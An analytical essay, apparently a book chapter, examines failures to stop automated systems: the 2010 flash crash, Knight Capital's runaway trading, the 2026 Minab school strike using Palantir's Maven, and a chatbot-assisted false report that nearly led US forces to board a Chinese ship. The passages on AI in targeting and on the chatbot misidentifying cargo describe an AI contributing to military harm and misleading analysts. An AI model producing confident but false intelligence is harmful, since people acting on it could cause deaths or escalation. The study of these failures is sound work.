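A president who waits risks losing the silos and perhaps the means of command. Calling an alarm false is also risky for the officer on duty, who could be wrong about the start of a nuclear war and may be punished even if right. The Independent reports that Soviet investigators reprimanded Petrov, largely for not keeping a detailed log during the five minutes he spent deciding. He said his hands had been full. The reprimand gave later officers a reason to report an alarm and let someone else decide.

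## Automated trading in 2010 and 2012

In the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers had a few minutes to compare one screen with another, but trading programs can do serious damage in less than a second. On 6 May 2010, American stock prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, in what is now known as the flash crash. Software paused the market during the crash. Writers on military AI later adapted the name into "flash war." On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the brokerage firm Knight Capital traded for about 45 minutes and cost the firm $460 million, and people had to stop the program themselves.

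### A sell order with no price limit

The flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint staff report on the crash in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's account at length.

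Prices were already unsteady and buyers scarce at 2:32 that afternoon, when a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a further fall. The press later identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it completed the order.

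Under the rule, the program sold more when volume rose, as if higher volume meant more buyers. But high-frequency traders, firms whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, also raise volume by trading the same contracts among themselves. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If these firms then resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the program sells 2,700, although no new buyer has arrived. According to the joint report, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds shortly before the low point, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

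Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many firms had also set their programs to pause after a sharp price move so staff could check the data. Each pause was prudent for the individual firm, but together the pauses removed buyers when sellers most needed them. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

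### Five seconds in Chicago

The last part of the fall was too fast for any human response. In a letter the SEC published, CME wrote that the E-mini dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1 percent, in about half a second. The final six points took five thousandths of a second, as stop orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level) triggered one another. CME's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

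The pause covered only one market. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) recounts that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. The one-cent trades were possible because dealers had posted token bids that they never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. Someone who had sold at half price still bore the loss because the price had not moved far enough to qualify, so whether a trade could be undone depended on the threshold officials chose.

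No person could have stopped the final half second of the fall, but the mutual fund company had more opportunity to act. According to the joint report, it had made another sale of this size within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole order on 6 May took about 20 minutes. Someone at the company chose the simpler rule, and its staff could have suspended it during the 13 minutes before the low point.

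### How much each cause mattered

The order looks too small to have caused the crash by size alone. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) used a formula fitted to about 400,000 ordinary stock orders to estimate how far five historic sales should have moved prices. The formula predicted a fall of 0.61 percent for the flash crash, but prices fell 5.12 percent. They suggest that the speed of the selling explains part of the gap. A very fast sale in 1987 also moved prices far more than predicted, while in 1929, when lenders spread forced sales over weeks, prices fell less than predicted. Both cases fit this explanation, but five crashes in very different markets cannot establish it.

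Kirilenko and colleagues used records identifying the account behind every trade to study how each group of traders behaved. They concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. When a price was about to move, these firms often took the last contracts available at the old price, leaving slower traders to deal at the new one. This costs the slower traders a little in calm conditions, but on 6 May it also used up the remaining buy orders faster. Other researchers could not easily check the finding because the CFTC ended academic access to the data after the first results came out.

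A weaker link between markets may also have contributed to the crash. Normally, when a large seller pushes the price down in one market, other traders buy there and resell elsewhere, which connects the seller to buyers in other markets. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, reports that prices of the same stock on different exchanges diverged seconds before the crash, a sign that this link was failing. Stocks whose prices diverged first also crashed first, according to INSEAD Knowledge. This timing is consistent with the failing link contributing to the crash, but traders may have withdrawn because they already saw trouble coming. Menkveld and Bart Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive" in *The Flash Crash*.

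In 2015 the US government named another suspect in the crash, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. It accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His guilty plea the next year does not show that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini market to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They thought the joint report had adequately explained the crash as the result of a large order sold disruptively into an unsettled market.

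They were less sure that the pause caused the recovery. CME Group (2010) credited it with letting buyers return, but CME was defending its own safeguard. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, were increasingly delayed as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. The labels appeared just after the pause, so it is hard to separate the effects of the labels and the pause using data from one afternoon.

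The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause and sold the other 40,000 while prices were rising, so buyers must have returned in large numbers. The pause gave their programs time to place orders while the price was not moving.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled its case against the firm, traces the failure to a program called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The program split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of its software and never retested Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order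 was complete.

In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting in each order, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

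On 1 August the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth server. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails about some early orders. The emails named the order-routing software and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for 212 customer orders that it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* that shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14.

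Some Knight employees and exchange officials sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers within minutes, according to *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch*, a news report reposted to the Infowarrior mailing list. Senior staff also saw a huge position building up in an internal account. But that account mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not tell where the position came from, and the monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy.

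Knight left its system connected while engineers looked for the fault. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This left those servers with Power Peg, and they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. The rollback would have been sensible if the new code had been to blame.

### What an earlier stop would have saved

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. An automatic limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by nearly $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

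| When trading stops | Loss at an even rate |
|---|---|
| Before 9:30, if someone acts on the emails | None |
| When the account reaches $2 million | About $0.14 million |
| Five minutes after the opening | About $51 million |
| After 45 minutes, as happened | $460 million |

Knight's losses were not spread evenly over time. The attempted fix brought in more servers, which suggests that the later minutes cost more and that stopping after five minutes would have saved more than $409 million. But Knight had received all 212 orders before the market opened, so the erroneous trading may have started at nearly its full rate. Much of the loss also became final only when Knight sold the shares, as Popper (2012) reported. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, found that the stocks in which Knight built up large positions moved about 4 percent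 during the error and took a day to return to normal. A smaller position would probably have cost less per share to sell.

Knight had not prepared to stop. It had 89 minutes after the emails began before the first faulty trade, and after that it needed only to disconnect one system. The SEC found that the technical staff had no guidance on when to do that. Disconnecting would have interrupted customers' orders, which would have harmed Knight's business as a broker, but far less than losing $10 million a minute. If a manager considered disconnecting and decided to give the engineers more time, that was a choice not to stop, but the SEC describes no such decision.

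Others had some part in the failure. The SEC approved the exchange's new program on 3 July, 29 days before it began. Experts quoted in Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012) partly blamed the exchange and the SEC for making more changes than trading firms could keep up with. Still, Knight had ignored a clear warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send faulty orders too.

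CME's pause worked on 6 May because the software only had to detect that the price was moving too far, not diagnose why. Knight, by contrast, kept trading while its engineers looked for a cause and then guessed wrong. But an automatic rule catches only the kind of error its designers had in mind. Knight's automatic limit on order prices did not cover orders meant for the opening auction, and it would have let through any number of unwanted orders at normal prices.

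### Price bands, market-wide halts and checks on orders

Two weeks after the flash crash, the SEC proposed pausing trading in any stock that moved 10 percent within five minutes, as WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes* reported. In 2013 exchanges began replacing these pauses with price bands, a system called limit up-limit down. For most large companies, the exchanges refuse trades more than 5 percent above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, they pause trading in the stock for five minutes. With bands in place, Accenture could not have traded at one cent, and nobody would have had to decide afterwards which trades to cancel.

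Regulators also tightened the rule for halting the whole market. The old rule required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, so it was not triggered on 6 May, when the Dow fell about 9 percent. Since 2013, trading has stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 percent, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 percent. CME still uses short pauses for its futures, typically two to ten seconds, according to Topstep Brokerage's *CME Velocity Logic*.

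The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block faulty or excessive orders before they reach an exchange, whereas price bands and market-wide halts act on prices after orders have arrived. By August 2012, the rule had applied to Knight for more than a year. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it, but they mostly listed existing controls and did not ask what would happen if the order-routing software failed. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

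In 2014 the SEC required exchanges and some other central trading systems to test their software and plan for failures, but it left out brokers such as Knight. In 2023 it proposed adding the largest brokers, and it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

### When a halt speeds up selling

Critics of halts argue that a trader who may soon be unable to sell has a reason to sell now, so as prices near the threshold, the rule helps push them across it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a halt rule makes prices more volatile and the threshold more likely to be reached, even when every trader behaves rationally.

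China provided the clearest real example. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall in its main index and closed it for the day after a 7 percent fall. The index reached both thresholds that afternoon. On 7 January it reached the first within 15 minutes of the opening and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

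The rule did not start the fall, which came as the Chinese currency was weakening and a ban on selling by large shareholders was about to expire. But after the first halt, prices could fall only two more percentage points before the market closed for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had to hurry. The American thresholds of 7 and 13 percent leave six points between the first and second halts, and the second does not end trading for the day.

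On 24 August 2015, trading in New York was disrupted because some securities were halted while others kept trading. The E-mini fell by its 5 percent limit before the stock market opened, and CME paused it from 9:25 to 9:30, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces an SEC research note. Traders thus lost their best guide to prices just before the opening, when SPY began trading 5.2 percent down. Price bands then caused nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like stocks). Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but with many of those shares paused they could not be sure of that value, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. Menkveld had found a similar broken link between prices in the flash crash, but in 2015 the safeguards helped to cause it.

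The American market-wide halt had its first real test in March 2020, when fear of the coronavirus triggered it on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. But trading resumed after every halt, and prices never fell to the second threshold.

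China has since turned to controls on individual traders. Under rules that took effect in July 2025, its stock exchanges treat an account as high-frequency if it places or cancels at least 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day. The exchanges can charge these accounts higher fees and monitor them more closely.

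## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a building in Minab, a city in southern Iran, that was by then the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. Military records described the site as a naval facility. The US military had a warning from 2019, when an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a tool with no link to the target database. Over the following months, critics and officials variously blamed a language model, the analysts who kept the target list, the software that processed it and the commanders who approved it.

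### The morning of 28 February

The bombing of Iran began at about 9:45 a.m. local time, and the school phoned parents to ask them to pick up their children. The provincial governor said missiles hit the school at about 10:45. Abdollah Karyanipak, who lost two sons there, said the school called him at about 11:10 and he was waiting at the front door when the first missile struck. Both accounts appear in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report.

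Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults. But the Associated Press, citing the same media, gives 168 as the total. The mission's count is probably the best available, because it is independent and close to the prosecutor's.

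The missiles were almost certainly American. Just Security describes a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door that day, and no other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. President Trump suggested, without evidence, that Iran might have fired them. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command (Centcom), acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. As of September, the administration had not directly accepted responsibility.

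### How Maven turns data into a strike

American planners chose targets with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts could not watch all the video that drones sent back. Google held the contract until 2018, when more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against it, and Palantir then took over. *Kill Chain*, an essay by Kevin Baker in Artificial Bureaucracy, gives the fullest public description of the present system. Baker pieced it together from product demonstrations, conference talks and training material, so it describes how Maven works in general, not how Centcom had set it up that February.

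1. Maven collects satellite images, radar, drone video, intercepted signals and existing databases in one place. Operators previously had to copy information between eight or nine separate systems.
2. Image-recognition software picks out possible targets and gives each a confidence score. Fixed sites that the military already knows about come from its target lists.
3. An operator turns a point on the map into a formal detection with three clicks, which puts it into the queue of possible targets.
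4. The target moves across the screen through a row of columns, one for each stage of the process.
5. The software ranks the available combinations of aircraft or ship and weapon, and an officer picks one.
6. Depending on who is using the system, the package goes to another officer for approval or straight to execution.

Before the war with Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post. Military procedure required legal advisers to review each target and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, to approve it. Cooper said in March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot."

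Language models have a smaller part in this than early coverage implied. Palantir added them in late 2024, years after the core system was running, to summarize documents and answer questions typed in ordinary English. Baker says they do not detect objects, combine sensor data or match weapons to targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, Anthropic's model, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026), however, reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. These accounts are consistent if Claude helped people search and sort material that Maven and its operators then used to nominate targets. In that case, Claude would still have had some influence over what analysts looked at, even though it did not create targets directly.

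### How a school stayed on the list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets abroad. Each entry has a number and an office responsible for keeping it up to date. Someone familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the office responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff. If an insider could not say which, the staff of each may have assumed that the other was updating the entry.

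The building had once been part of the naval base. Satellite images show a wall between it and the base from 2015, new entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. According to Baker, nobody had updated the database entry since at least 2013. The Decoder cites a report that the military's images of the site were seven years old. Images from 2019 would already have shown the wall and the play area, so old pictures alone can't explain the mistake. Somebody also needed to check whether the building in them still matched its database entry.

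The analyst did ask in 2019. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on typing. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody corrected the entry. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which paid more attention to Iranian missiles and to China and North Korea.

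Several checks could still have caught the error in the weeks before the strike. One was target vetting, an optional procedure in American doctrine that tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Centcom carried it out. Reviewers would also normally take a last look 24 to 48 hours before a strike (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). If something looked odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but nobody has said publicly whether they asked.

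Commanders may also have overridden a direct warning. CNN's sources said in July that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that these alerts were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. Two of the sources told Cohen that commanders went ahead for "expediency," in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has published nothing that confirms or refutes their account.

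The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked to reduce civilian harm. It had hired about 166 people for this work from 2022 and eliminated their positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. Bloomberg later investigated and put the cut at about 90 percent. Centcom's own team shrank from ten people to one, and no one on it looked at the Minab site before the strike, according to the summary in Калинин (2026), *Провал разведки и технологий*.

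### A thousand targets in a day

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Centcom did not have enough staff to examine every target carefully during that first day, but this leaves open whether anyone needed to.

Baker's account of the pace relies on a series of army exercises called Scarlet Dragon. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, about 2,000 people worked on targeting. In the exercises, twenty soldiers using Maven handled the same volume. By 2024 the goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which works out as

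3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 3.6 seconds per decision,

or 72 seconds for each decision if twenty people share the work. Baker writes that at this speed nobody was going to look the school up on a search engine. That is true of 72 seconds, but the number comes from an exercise. The first day of the war averaged about 42 targets an hour, and twenty people working around the clock would have had almost 29 minutes for each.

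They also did not have to start that morning. Suppose a proper review takes 20 minutes, enough to compare two satellite images and search a public map. Reviewing 1,000 targets then takes

1,000 × 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 333 analyst-hours,

or about one eight-hour day for 42 people. The ten civilian-harm specialists Centcom used to have could have done it in just over four working days. All 13,000 targets of the first month would have taken about 4,300 hours, roughly a working week for 108 people. Twenty minutes is a guess, and a hard case could take much longer. But the Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" building their target lists, so several hundred more for checking the first day's share was within their means.

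Commanders had a reason to strike many places at once, because an enemy that survives the first hours can scatter its forces and hit back. Two people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that its speed had reduced Iran's ability to do so. This is a good reason to fire quickly, but many targets can be checked long before an attack. The United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades, and the school had stood behind its own wall for about ten years. A review at any point in those ten years would have found it. Some targets do need fresh intelligence, such as a missile launcher that moves every night. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks, which would have competed for analysts' time. But if the staff could not finish in time, commanders could have left the unchecked buildings for the second or third day. Even if a fleeting opportunity fixed the hour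 of the first attack, a naval compound that had been in the same place for years could still have been struck on Monday.

### Who or what to blame

In the first days, suspicion focused on Claude because it was reportedly helping with the campaign, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had just quarreled publicly over whether the military could use it in fully autonomous weapons. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, "including the use of the Maven Smart System," had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times.

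By then reporters had another explanation. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary inquiry pointed to outdated DIA data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued the next day that relying on such data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. A week later, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the blame lay with humans, the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. Albergotti added that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it could have compared more images and found the school online.

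AI probably could have found the school, but the military already had software that could compare satellite images, and the school still stayed on the list. Such software helps only if someone runs it on the building in question. Blaming "humans" is also vague, because one person had noticed the change and recorded it.

Baker objected to the search for an algorithm to blame. He argued that the important change was in the procedure. In his account, the designers of the new process saw meetings, reports and arguments between officers as delay and removed them, which also removed the occasions when someone might have said that a target looked wrong. He wrote that calling the result an AI problem gives the people who made those choices "a place to hide."

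Baker's best evidence comes from a study of the 2003 air war against Iraq by John Fyfe, an Air Force officer. British officers led some shifts in the coalition's operations center. They worked under tighter rules and questioned more strikes, and their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The comparison makes it plausible that slowing down reduces harm, but it can't isolate that effect, because nobody assigned strikes to shifts at random and stricter rules would reduce harm even if the officers had been no more careful. Another of Baker's examples is weaker evidence about a strike on a school, because it involves targets who move about and hide. Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's high-value targeting in that war, recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target.

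Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, blamed the Pentagon more directly in Lawfare in April. She thought the flaw was a poor process for choosing targets, whether or not it included AI. She pointed out that the United States had made similar errors without AI, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. A review of more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. The Pentagon had developed policies to reduce such mistakes and then scrapped them. Crootof also thought AI could make these mistakes more frequent by letting each operator attack more targets. When she wrote, the link between the staff cuts and this strike was an inference. Bloomberg's report that no civilian-harm specialist had checked the site strengthened that inference, although one cannot know what a full team would have found.

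The UN mission published its findings on 17 September. It concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact," according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, in The Korea Times, 2026). That rules out a stray missile or a blast from the base next door, but not a mistake about what the building was. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Crootof had earlier written that nobody should be criminally liable for an act of war unless they acted willfully. Resolving this disagreement may depend on the warnings CNN described, because an officer who approves a target after learning that its file is years out of date is harder to excuse than one who was never told.

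Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry followed within days. It listed the misread intelligence and old images, and added excessive trust in Maven. It said some people at Centcom had expected the system to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. If both statements are accurate, some users were relying on Maven to check the data while Palantir expected the users to do it.

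This partly restores the case against the technology, which Albergotti's sources had dismissed in March. Maven presented an old record alongside new ones and cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, though it did not invent the target. But if, as CNN reported, the Pentagon's targeting software was already displaying warnings about old data, overconfidence in Maven cannot explain why senior officers ignored them. Perhaps junior staff trusted the software while their superiors, who saw the warnings, were in a hurry. It is not clear from the published accounts whether the people who trusted Maven were the same people who ignored the warnings.

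### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

A very similar mistake happened in 1999, without Maven. During NATO's air war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Baker takes this account from *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) by Jon Lindsay, a scholar who served as a Navy intelligence officer in that war.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had demanded 2,000 targets, and staff were under pressure to find them. The CIA nominated only one target during the war, the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-supply agency. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they estimated the position from three outdated maps. The building they picked was 440 meters from the headquarters, and the Chinese embassy had recently moved into it. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database of facilities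 still listed the embassy at its old address. Reviewers checked the target several times, but each check relied on the one before. Lindsay, who called the strike "an immense error, perfectly packaged" in his journal, describes this as circular reporting, because the growing pile of documents looked like independent confirmation but repeated a single error.

On the night of the attack, an intelligence analyst called headquarters with doubts. When the officers there asked specifically about collateral damage, he could not name a concern, and they let the mission continue. He had reached someone who could have stopped the bombers, but that person expected him to prove the target was wrong.

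In both cases, one part of the government had information that was missing from another part's database, and repeated reviews failed to catch the gap. In Belgrade, the analysts meant to hit a real military office but got its location wrong, whereas in Minab the missiles hit the intended coordinates but the description of the site was wrong. Belgrade shows that people can make this kind of mistake with paper maps and slides. That does not absolve Maven, because a faster process can produce more targets, and therefore more errors, from the same flawed data. If one entry in 200 were badly out of date, a list of 1,000 targets would include five such sites, and a list of 13,000 would include 65.

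### People who check a machine's suggestions

Experiments give some idea of how likely a reviewer is to catch such an entry. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among people who knew a lot. A short course on Maven might therefore leave an officer more trusting than no course would. But the participants were members of the public judging pictures in a survey, with no lives at stake.

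An older experiment is closer to what Bloomberg described. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and some without. The computer was very reliable but occasionally missed an event. People who had its help missed more of those events than people without it, because they had come to take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong. Centcom staff who expected Maven to flag old data would have made the same mistake.

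Real cases are harder to interpret. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof names automation bias as a primary cause. The ship's combat system had marked the airliner as a fighter, but the Navy's inquiry concluded that the system had worked as designed and that the crew, under attack from small boats, had misread accurate data to fit what they expected. That sounds more like confirmation bias, which would have been a danger with any display.

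The best-known claims about rushed approval concern Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as possible targets. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army's own sample had found the system wrong about 10 percent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute is largely about what the analysts did, and a rule requiring independent examination does not show how long they spent on each target.

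An officer who approves a target in 20 or 72 seconds is formally a human in the loop and is also easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this position the "moral crumple zone." Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system. Nissenbaum had described the reverse, in which people shift blame to the computer. Both happened within three weeks of the Minab strike, when blame fell first on Claude and then on the analysts. These explanations largely left out the officials who had set the pace and cut the staff.

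### The unpublished inquiry and the repairs

An officer from outside Centcom submitted a report on the strike in April, and Centcom kept it. The DIA would normally also review all the intelligence on such a strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered it to. An official told Cohen that the inquiry replaced that review, but Cohen's other sources suspected damage control. A year earlier, a DIA review of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" Iran's program, and the agency's director later lost his job. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold back the Minab report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not announced a release date on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

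Some proposed fixes would add automation. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that linking the databases would help, and that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. That check would have caught this school. But it would also give staff another reason to assume that a target without a warning is safe to strike, and it would be of little use if commanders could dismiss the warnings.

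The Pentagon has been slower to add people. According to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, the month of the strike. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor in November that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. If he is right, better databases will not remove the pressure to skip a check.

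### Could someone have taken the school off the list?

Recent versions of the Tomahawk, unlike nuclear missiles, can receive a new target in flight, so the point of no return (question 1) came at most a few minutes before the explosion. The stop window had opened by 2017, when the play area was visible from space, and so lasted about nine years. That was enough time to do a 20-minute check and correct one database entry many thousands of times over (question 2), so no technical limit prevented anyone from stopping the strike.

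Wilhelm's order to turn east in 1914 would have required a new railway timetable, but leaving one building in Minab off a list of 1,000 would not have required a new plan. The military already had procedures for doing it, and had employed specialists to look for such cases before dismissing most of those specialists.

For most of those nine years, different people had the knowledge and the authority needed to remove the target. The analyst who noticed the changes could not alter the target database, and the commanders who could have dropped the target never saw the note. During that period, the military *had not prepared to stop*. If CNN's sources are right about the last weeks, however, officers with the authority to wait knew that the intelligence was old, even if they did not know that the building was a school. In that case, they *chose not to stop*, in the sense that they approved targets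 they had been told to check again.

They would have lost little by waiting. The first day's attack would have had fewer targets, and an officer who asked for more time might have had to explain the delay to superiors who wanted a fast start. The inquiry's report could show whether a warning was attached to the Minab entry itself or only to the whole list, and who decided to go ahead despite it.

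## The false report on a Chinese ship and the war games

The missiles at Minab hit a country that the United States was already fighting. Later that spring, during the same war, American forces prepared to board a ship from China, a nuclear power with which the United States was at peace. They were acting on a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to start. Few publicly known events come closer to the common fear that military AI could draw two great powers into war, as railway timetables supposedly did in 1914.

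### The analyst's report

CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article described a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report circulated across the US military and caused immediate alarm.

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees the American military's commando units. According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot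 was a commercial product or a government system, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026).

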